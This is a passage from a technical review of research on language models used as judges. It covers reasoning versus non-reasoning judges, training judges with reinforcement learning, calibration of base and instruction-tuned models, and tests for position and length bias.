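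Reasoning may help mainly by letting the judge solve the problem itself, which would explain the weak results on knowledge questions. A judge can recompute a price from the discount, but it can't work out the date of a treaty it never learned. Reasoning may even make its grading worse, since GPT-4o's grading in *No Free Labels* got worse when it used its own wrong answer as a reference.

Safety questions are different because the right verdict depends on a policy. Reasonable people disagree about when a model should refuse, and a judge can't deduce a developer's rules from the two answers it is comparing. Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95.3% on safety without thinking when it was given a rubric that defined a good refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. With thinking but no rubric, it reached 87.7%. The rubric also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter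 judge (84.5% against 71.7%), but it lowered the accuracy of the smallest judge, which probably couldn't follow it.

I discount the rubric's lead somewhat. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the better answer is nearly always a refusal in some safety subsets and a helpful reply in another. A rubric tailored to the subset could therefore reveal part of the label. A developer's real rubric would have to cover both requests that should be refused and requests that should be answered.

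Thinking also adds more overhead when measured in tokens than in total computation, which is what Jayarao and colleagues measured. Total computation includes reading the prompt and both answers, which a judge has to do with or without thinking. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens and found that thinking used 3.4 times as many on a set of safety questions and 11.2 times as many on a broad set of instructions.

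To solve this, they trained a small network, called a router, that reads the question and both answers and decides whether the judge should think. Training maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping average computation below a set limit. In effect, the router turns thinking on only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra computation. A router can go wrong on unfamiliar questions, so they gave extra weight in training to the examples where it did badly.

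On questions like those it was trained on, the router used about half the compute of a judge that always reasons, while matching and often exceeding its accuracy. It could exceed that accuracy only because reasoning had turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. When the researchers asked the 4-billion-parameter judge whether a case needed reasoning, it answered yes almost every time, so its answers didn't help decide when to use reasoning.

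### Small and large judges

All the judges discussed so far have been small. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges have less room to improve from thinking, because they already get more right without it. However, the largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested larger ones in *Multi-Crit*. Each question comes with images, and the judge has to say which of two answers is better on one named criterion at a time, such as clarity or freedom from invented details, so guessing scores 50%. One part of the test covers open-ended tasks like describing a picture. The other covers reasoning problems and includes only pairs in which both final answers are right or both are wrong, so the judge has to assess the reasoning itself.

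| Judge | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning, no thinking | Reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 59.1% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% | 73.9% |

Both small judges improved with thinking, and neither large judge changed by more than chance could explain. The InternVL comparison isolates the effect of thinking better, because it uses the same weights with thinking turned on or off. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL were trained separately, so its 14-point gain on reasoning problems may partly reflect the extra training.

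Noisy labels can't easily explain why thinking stopped helping the large judges. The researchers kept a label only if the annotators agreed on it, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. The best judges were still wrong on about 30% of open-ended comparisons, so they had plenty of room to improve.

Another of their measures suggests that the small judges were missing trade-offs between criteria. Xiong and colleagues took cases where people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other answer on others, and checked whether the judge noticed any trade-off. On the reasoning problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL noticed one in only 36% of cases without thinking. In the rest, it picked the same winner on every criterion in conflict, as if it had formed one overall impression and repeated it. The thinking version noticed a trade-off in 83% of cases. The 32-billion-parameter model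 managed 71% without thinking, so the larger model could often keep the criteria apart even without reasoning first.

The closed models in the same study follow a similar pattern, although they differ in much more than reasoning. On open-ended tasks, OpenAI's reasoning-trained o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 scored between 68.5% and 69.7%, and the older GPT-4o, without such training, scored 69.6%. On the reasoning problems, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the other three scored between 77% and 81%. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers dropped pairs on which GPT-4o and two other judges all agreed, which could have made the remaining pairs unusually hard for GPT-4o.

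### Consistency and bias

A judge can also become more reliable by being harder to distract. Jayarao and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items, changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge stuck to its choice:

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
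| Attribute an answer to a named model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Attribute an answer to a member of a social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant fact about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Make the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Every average went up with thinking on, but the gains were uneven. Consistency when the answer order changed rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on mathematics and code, but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. It seems that the judge relied on position mainly when it didn't know which answer was right, so the order mattered much less once it could work that out. On hard chat, naming the source of an answer changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off.

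Length bias remained the biggest problem. On hard chat pairs, the thinking judge changed its verdict 28% of the time when another model padded the worse answer. Some of those changes are probably noise rather than bias, because the judge samples its output at random. The study doesn't separate the two, so the table overstates the remaining bias, and thinking may have improved the figures partly by reducing noise.

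Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built Sage, a benchmark that scores judges only on consistency. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders, with ties allowed. One measure is how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Another is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, which detects circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

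Neither measure requires knowing the correct answer, so the test is cheap to run, but a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score. In practice, judges that did badly on Sage also tended to make more errors on labelled benchmarks.

The usual Sage prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. The table shows how often some of the judges contradicted themselves:

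| Judge | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |

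Feng and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that weaker judges need the explanation on hard questions, while the strongest do as well or better without it. The smallest Qwen3 model did about as well either way, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a top model, was more consistent when it gave only a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons internally before it answers, even when the prompt forbids an explanation. Multi-Crit is better evidence that large judges gain less from reasoning.

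DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason internally, became clearly less consistent on close calls when it explained itself. The researchers suspect that this happens because judges pick new criteria for each pair. A judge might praise one answer for its brevity and, in the next comparison, praise another for its detail. When judges wrote a rubric once per question and applied it to every pair, contradictions fell by 16%. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning effort went from low to high.

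### Training a judge to reason

The Qwen3 models learned to reason by solving problems, and the skill carried over to judging without special training. Developers can also train a model to reason specifically about verdicts. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods, which all start from pairs of answers where the better one is known.

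In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger teacher model writes explanations and verdicts, the developer keeps those with the right verdict, and the judge learns to imitate them. Direct preference optimisation also uses the explanations with the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to make them less likely than those with the right one. Reinforcement learning uses no teacher. The judge writes its own reasoning, and the developer checks only the final verdict against the label. JudgeLRM and RM-R1, both from 2025, were trained with reinforcement learning.

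JudgeLRM uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, which is easiest to follow with the jacket example. The label says that answer A, the correct one, is better. Suppose the judge writes eight separate pieces of reasoning about the pair, and five of them end in A. In the simplest version of the reward, those five get 1 and the other three get 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each piece of reasoning then gets an advantage

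advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation

which is about +0.77 for the five that were right and −1.29 for the three that were wrong. The update makes every token in the five successful texts a little more likely and every token in the other three a little less likely. The developer repeats this over thousands of pairs. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair, so the useful pairs are those the judge sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

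The reward depends only on the verdict, so reasoning that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason gets the same reward as sound reasoning. For example, one reasoning text may choose answer A after checking that 80% of 100 is 80, while another may choose A because it is shorter. Over many pairs, a purely random reason gets less reward than a sound one because it leads to the right verdict only half the time. But if shorter answers are better in 80% of the training pairs, choosing them is often rewarded, and the judge may learn to prefer shorter answers as well as to check arithmetic. That preference would be a systematic error learned from the training data.

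Sage offers a test of this because Feng and colleagues compared two sizes of JudgeLRM with the Qwen2.5 models they were built on. On the hard questions, the original 7-billion-parameter model contradicted itself on 81.5% of pairs. Choosing at random among A, B and a tie would give 67%, so the model must have had a strong position bias. Reinforcement learning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate to 64.3% but raised the 3-billion-parameter model's from 68.7% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues think that the training data contained human biases and that the smaller model picked them up more readily.

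M-Prometheus, a pair of judges built on the same two Qwen2.5 models but trained on 480,000 written evaluations, did better overall. The smaller judge contradicted itself on 49.0% of pairs and the larger on 52.8%. In mathematics, however, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM did better, contradicting itself on 40.4% of pairs compared with 49.1% for M-Prometheus. This again suggests that reasoning helps mostly when there is something to compute.

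Reasoning training can also be too narrow to help. Xiong and colleagues tested three models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and reading charts. The models got better at those tasks but worse at noticing trade-offs when they judged other models' reasoning. Their training had rewarded correct final answers, and in this part of Multi-Crit the final answer doesn't distinguish the two candidates. The Qwen3-VL thinking models, which had much broader training, improved on the same test.

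### Judging answers from newer models

Developers train a judge on answers from existing models, then use it to judge answers from later ones. Singh and colleagues simulated this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. The strong models were mostly newer. Each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. They trained three judge models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or both, for nine combinations of judge model and training method.

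All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The loss comes largely from the mismatch between the answers the judges were trained on and the ones they evaluated. When the researchers trained the judges on strong models' answers instead, eight of the nine were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones, which would be unlikely if strong models' mistakes were simply harder to spot.

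Retraining on the strong models' answers recovered between 0.3 and 7.6 points. Judges trained by supervised fine-tuning alone gained the least. The retrained judges remained about as good on the old models' answers as the judges they replaced, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge on new answers worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch, so a developer needn't discard a judge with every new release. The developer still needs labels for the new answers, which are easy to get for mathematics problems with an answer key and much harder for most other work.

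Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on new answers to questions from the training set with their accuracy on questions they had never seen. The judges did worse on unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. The 24-billion-parameter judge generally lost the most. It had probably memorised some of the solutions during training, so testing a judge on questions from its training set can inflate its score even if every answer is new.

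These judges all learned from a teacher's explanations, so this experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning would produce judges that rely less on memorised answers. It might, because those judges would have to discover for themselves what reasoning works.

### What a single written verdict leaves out

Reasoning can make feedback worse in one way even when the verdicts get better, because it can hide the judge's doubt. Without reasoning, a judge might give answer A a probability of 0.7, which a developer can use as a measure of doubt. With reasoning, the judge first writes something like "so answer A is correct", and the probability it then gives A is close to 1. The developer would see the doubt only by running the judge several times. In ten runs, perhaps seven of the texts would favour A and three B.

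Bai and colleagues ran into this problem in their early work on AI feedback. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were so extreme that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60% before using them as training labels. The models trained on these labels behaved better.

Scores lose information in the same way. Suppose a judge without reasoning gives two answers probability-weighted scores of 7.6 and 7.9. With reasoning, it may well give both an 8, which erases the difference. This matters most when the answers are close in quality, as they usually are when a judge ranks several answers from one policy.

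Sage provides indirect evidence. Feng and colleagues checked how often a judge's scores and its pairwise choices agreed about which answer was better. On the hard questions, they agreed more often for nine of the thirteen judges when the judge gave no explanation. For DeepSeek V3, the rate rose from 20% to 30%. Agreement fell for the other four, including Llama 3.1 8B and the two smaller Qwen3 models, so explaining seems to make some judges lose information, while others need to do it. The measure doesn't show which verdicts were right, and it can't outweigh a 19-point gain in accuracy on mathematics and code. The lost information could matter more for close calls about style or helpfulness, where thinking adds little accuracy.

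Developers can recover the judge's uncertainty by running it several times and counting the verdicts. Xiong and colleagues did this, counting a pair as correct only if the judge was right on every criterion. Majority voting raised o4-mini's score from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended tasks and from 53.2% to 57.9% on reasoning problems. GPT-4o gained a similar amount, but the other judges didn't improve reliably. Each vote requires the judge to reason from scratch, so ten votes take ten times as much compute as one.

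## Base models and instruction-tuned models as judges

Almost every judge described so far is an instruction-tuned model. A base model has only learned to predict text, but it can also judge if the prompt makes the verdict the natural next word. For the two jacket answers, the prompt might end with "The better answer is:". Suppose the model then gives the token "A" a probability of 0.42, "B" 0.18, and other tokens the remaining 0.40. Dividing 0.42 by the combined probability of "A" and "B", 0.60, gives a 70% preference for A.

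An instruction-tuned model usually gets the question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. It writes its verdict as text, but developers can also read probabilities from it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) takes the probabilities of the scores 1 to 9 from GPT-4o and three small judges, with and without a short explanation before the score. But chat models often open with "Certainly" or "Sure", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the probabilities at that first word are a poor guide to accuracy.

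Researchers often show a base model some solved examples but give an instruction-tuned model only the instruction, so any gap between them could come from the tuning or from the examples. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) prompted its models this way, then tested three of the tuned models with examples as well. Their rate of preferring their own responses changed by at most 4 points. This suggests that examples have little effect on the tuned models, but it doesn't show how much they affected the base models.

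The format can matter a lot for base models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had base Llama 3 models judge whether claims were true, whether mathematical solutions were correct and which of two replies was better. Without solved examples, the models often did no better than chance, even with a highly optimised prompt. They did far better when given correctly labelled examples to learn from.

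### The feedback model in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues used both kinds of judge in 2022. Their standard feedback model was a base model. Its prompt included a few solved examples, one of 16 principles picked at random, and the pair of responses to compare. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the training label. The step-by-step version used a model trained with human feedback and recast the prompt as a dialogue. Because the model, the prompt format and the use of step-by-step reasoning all changed together, comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

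Bai and colleagues tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could pick the better of two replies, using 438 pairs they had written or ranked themselves. Accuracy rose with size, and step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models significantly. They expected models above 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences.

The base model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated on these pairs, and training on those probabilities worked much better than rounding each label to 0 or 1. The step-by-step labels were not as well calibrated, so they were limited to between 40% and 60%. A looser limit of 20% to 80% helped less.

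This may be because a reward model typically gets a probability by passing the difference between two scores through the logistic function. To match a label of 0.99, the scores must differ by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, while a label of 0.6 requires a difference of only about 0.4. Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. But the limit doesn't make the labels reflect how uncertain the judge was, since it turns both 0.65 and 0.99 into 0.6.

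### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the tuning from that of the chat template. They took six open-weight models with both a base and an instruction-tuned version, and gave them multiple-choice exam questions with four options. The tuned version answered twice, once with exactly the base model's prompt and once inside its chat template. Calibration error is in percentage points:

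| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Error, base | Error, tuned | Error, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

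With the prompt held fixed, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7. In all three families the larger tuned model was much better calibrated than the smaller one, so tuning seems to harm calibration less in larger models.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version doesn't show which stage of tuning worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration after each stage on LLaMA-7B. Training on example instructions and responses made it worse, and more passes over the data generally made it worse still. Responses generated by an OpenAI model worsened it more than ones written by volunteers, perhaps because the model's responses were less varied. Reinforcement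 learning on preferences, the next stage, did not significantly worsen it further.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhu and colleagues ran the preference stage with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, and in the same study LoRA also prevented most of the damage from instruction tuning. The preference stage may have looked harmless because LoRA limited the damage, or because the model was already badly calibrated when the stage began. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report had linked preference training to worse calibration, and an experiment on one 7-billion-parameter model doesn't overturn that.

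### From answers to verdicts

All these results concern a model's confidence in its own answers. A judge has to estimate how likely its verdict on an answer from another source is to be right, which may be a different skill.

Another test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is closer to judging. They showed the model one exam option at a time, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". With the same prompt, average calibration error was about 10 points for the base models and 27 for the tuned ones, and the tuned model had the higher error in every pair.

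A base model can have a low calibration error and still be a poor judge. One option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option a 25% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, where lower is better, measures the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and always answering 25% scores 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of only 2 points on this test, but its Brier score was 0.188, no better than the constant guess. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.099 as a base model and 0.103 after tuning, so both versions could tell right options from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that in small base models from the Pythia family, calibration on exam questions improved with size because the larger models became less confident, while accuracy stayed close to chance.

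The tuned models' overconfidence would make them lenient graders. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged 135% to 243% when each option appeared in the user's message and 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own reply. GPT-5.2 was also 8 to 22 points more confident in answers framed as its own. A developer who wants a model to check its own work can therefore reduce the problem by pasting the answer into a user message.

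### How much judging ability a base model has

Base models may be able to judge quality better than their verdicts suggest. Wen and colleagues tried to elicit this ability without human labels. Their method starts from a few random labels and adds others one at a time, choosing the label to which the base model assigns the highest probability given all the rest. It also corrects contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. They then train the base model on the finished labels. This worked as well as training on the correct labels for truthfulness and mathematics, and better than training on human annotators' labels for choosing the better of two replies.

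It also beat the ordinary chat models by a large margin on all three tasks. But Wen and colleagues gave the chat models only a plain prompt, while the base models had learned from many labelled examples of the exact task. The result shows that instruction tuning isn't necessary for good judging, but the unequal conditions leave open whether base models are better judges.

The method did no better than chance on a test where the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one. A base model can't discover a preference that only the developer has, so a developer with unusual standards still has to state them or supply labels.

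Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, asked whether a base model can predict a judge's scores for its own answers. Qwen3-4B-Base answered open-ended prompts and rated each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same answers. Their measure of agreement, which they call calibration, is

agreement = (1 − average miss / 9)²

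where the average miss is the mean gap between the two sets of ratings. This differs from calibration in the usual sense, since it involves neither a probability nor a correct answer. After seeing a few examples, the untrained base model reached 0.63 on one test set, which corresponds to missing by just under 2 points. GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for picking five of the ten digits at random.

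Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. A judge's scores tend to cluster, so a model that always gave the most typical scores would do better than random. In both of the examples that the researchers print in full, the base model gave itself the same five scores, including 8 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave those answers 1 and 2. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the base model was repeating its usual scores rather than assessing each answer.

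The training results are more convincing. The researchers alternated between reinforcement learning, which rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions, and direct training on GPT-5.4's scores. Agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.73 with 160 different prompts, and from 0.50 to 0.75 for Llama-3-8B-Base. It also rose when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring, so the models hadn't just learned GPT-5.4's quirks. GPT-5.4 still had to score about 19,000 answers, because the model wrote eight answers per prompt and saw each prompt 15 times. The study has one training run per condition, no human labels and no instruction-tuned model for comparison.

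### Direct comparisons on judge test sets

Very few studies compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on a test set for judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures the calibration of verdicts on JudgeBench, but its 14 judges are post-trained models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so it can't show what post-training changed.

The closest match is an experiment in *RewardBench 2* (2025). The researchers trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from either the base or the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B:

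| Part of the test | From the base model | From the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| Staying on topic | 83.2 | 90.7 |
| Ties | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Average | 64.9 | 72.8 |

Almost half of the tuned model's lead comes from the ties category, where several answers are equally good and a reward model should score them alike. The two versions' mathematics scores barely differ. This fits the idea that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model what a good reply looks like and adds little to its ability to find mistakes. Both versions score answers in the same way, so the format can't explain the gap. But both are reward models with a lot of further training, and the gap between a prompted base model and a prompted chat model might be quite different.

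This evidence gives developers good reason to use an instruction-tuned judge when they need a verdict from a simple prompt. A base model is more attractive when its probabilities will be used as training labels, as in Constitutional AI. It might also be useful as a second judge, because as models improve, the mistakes of instruction-tuned models become similar faster than those of base models.

### When calibration matters

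Poor calibration does little harm if only the winner of each comparison counts, as in most benchmark rankings. It matters much more when people use a judge's confidence to choose which verdicts to review. Suppose a judge gets 150 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and people can review 200. If 110 of the mistakes are among the 200 least confident verdicts, only 40 remain in the other 800, an error rate of 5%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the review catches about 30 mistakes and the error rate in the other 800 stays at about 15%.

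*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to do this with a guarantee. The developer picks an acceptable error rate and uses a human-labeled sample to set a threshold for the judge's uncertainty. When the judge's uncertainty about an answer exceeds the threshold, it searches the web for evidence. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and passes the case to a person.

A labelled sample like this makes some overconfidence harmless. If a judge reports 95% whenever it should report 70%, and 99% whenever it should report 90%, the developer can set a higher threshold. But the method needs wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than right ones, and instruction tuning may have weakened that ordering too. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' plots of the tuned models' confidence, correct and incorrect options were generally hard to tell apart, although the plots pool six models and the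 ordering could be better within each one.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. A policy's answers change during training, so a threshold set at the start may not remain valid. For work that people can't grade reliably, there are no trustworthy labels for setting the threshold.

Developers with access to the judge's weights have other fixes available. *Calibrating LLM Judges* trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the judge's internal activations to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. The probe's estimates were better calibrated than those based on the judge's stated confidence or repeated verdicts, and they took about a tenth of the compute.

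Developers who use a closed model usually have to measure its calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the published reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results.

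## Tests that change only what should not matter

Researchers can find some of a judge's errors without labels by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether the verdict changes. With the two jacket answers, they might swap the order, claim that 90% of readers preferred the wrong answer, attach an invented citation to it, pad it with extra sentences, or mention that its author likes hiking. None of this affects what the jacket cost, so if the judge then picks a different answer, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong. A judge that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged over the two versions. It may be wrong far more often, because the test misses pairs where the judge prefers the worse answer both times.

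Judges also change some verdicts at random, so a good test needs to measure how often that happens when the input stays the same. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran each judge twice on the original pair and once on the altered one. On pairs from preference datasets, GPT-4o repeated its verdict 92.5% of the time when nothing changed and 77.6% of the time when the answers were swapped. So order accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of the changes and noise for the other 7.5. Many later studies leave out the rerun and so overstate the bias.

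The method also relies on the researcher being right about what shouldn't matter. When Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to science and mathematics questions in an emotional tone, GPT-4o changed 30% of its verdicts, compared with 0.2% when it judged the unchanged answers again. But an emotional tone, such as regret, arguably makes a worked solution worse, so some of those changes may be reasonable.

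### Repeatable judges and valid judges

Norman and colleagues showed MT-Bench pairs to all 21 of their judges in both orders and measured position bias. They also had 17 of the judges repeat each verdict three to five times, on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The table gives some of the results, with the repeats from MT-Bench:

| Judge | Repeats matching its majority verdict | Position bias | Changed by order, MT-Bench | Changed by order, JudgeBench |
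|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.4% | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.7% | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.3% | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

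Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The two most repeatable judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also the two most biased. Repeatability shows only that a judge has little noise, but a judge is valid only if its verdict depends on the quality of the answers.

The published bias figures are probably twice as large as they should be under their stated definition. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in both orders on 19 of 100 pairs and is consistent on the other 81. The first answer then wins 38 + 81 = 119 of 200 verdicts, or 59.5%, which is a bias of 0.095. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of pairs, so its published bias of 0.192 is too high for that definition unless it called many ties. The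 published figures look more like the gap between the two positions' win rates. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it means Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 60% of the time, not 69%.

MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B, but its changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so it has almost no position bias on average. Much of this was noise, since a single verdict differed from the majority of three repeats 5.7% of the time, which implies that two identical runs disagree on about 11% of pairs. Repeated voting would therefore help MiniMax M2.7 a good deal but hardly help Qwen 3 8B.

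Before they tested the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning-trained judges would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because they had switched it off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited it to 128 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found DeepSeek V3.2 "almost immune" to position bias with thinking mode on. It measured how performance varies with the order of information, so its results aren't directly comparable with Norman and colleagues' results. But Jayarao and colleagues also found that thinking made the same judge more consistent when the answers swapped places.

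Reasoning seems to reduce position bias only when there is something to work out. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters made economic choices that are partly a matter of taste. Asking them to reason first made position bias several times stronger in three of the models. In the fourth, it made the bias stronger and reversed its direction.

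### Harder pairs and other tasks

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order matters most when the two answers are close in quality. The JudgeBench results fit this if "close" means hard for the judge to tell apart. On average, order changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which get about 96% of JudgeBench pairs right, were more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

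A swap test can miss many of a judge's errors. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the answers were swapped. It was wrong in one of the two orders on each of these pairs, which accounts for about 19 points of error. Its actual error rate was 32%, so it must have preferred the wrong answer in both orders on roughly another 13% of pairs.

A judge with little position bias on one task can have a lot on another. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compare a machine learning research proposal with a copy that contains a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, which barely responds to order on MT-Bench, showed one of the most visible order effects. In the order where it chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge*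 (2026) tested it on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and found 908 pairs on which its verdict depended on the order. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of them, and whichever came first on one.

More accurate judges tend to be less sensitive to the order of the answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the answers on LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, while the four MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Across the eight judges they tested, accuracy and sensitivity to order had a correlation of −0.96. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that is right 90% of the time can change its verdict on at most 20% of pairs. Qwen3 and MiniMax are also different model families, so the drop in sensitivity between them can't show what size alone contributes.

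### Natural length and padding

The evidence on length seems contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). But when Yang and colleagues added a fixed string of harmless padding, they measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 even for the MiniMax models. Jayarao and colleagues also found that padding the worse answer changed many verdicts, even with thinking on.

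The correlation shows whether longer answers win more often among answers that chatbots wrote normally. Length and quality are hard to separate in such answers, because the extra text may be a step the other answer lacks or mere repetition. If a judge wrongly favors the longer answer in some pairs and the shorter one in others, the correlation can be zero even though length distorts many verdicts. A padding test instead changes only the length within the same pair, so any change in the verdict beyond noise comes from the padding.

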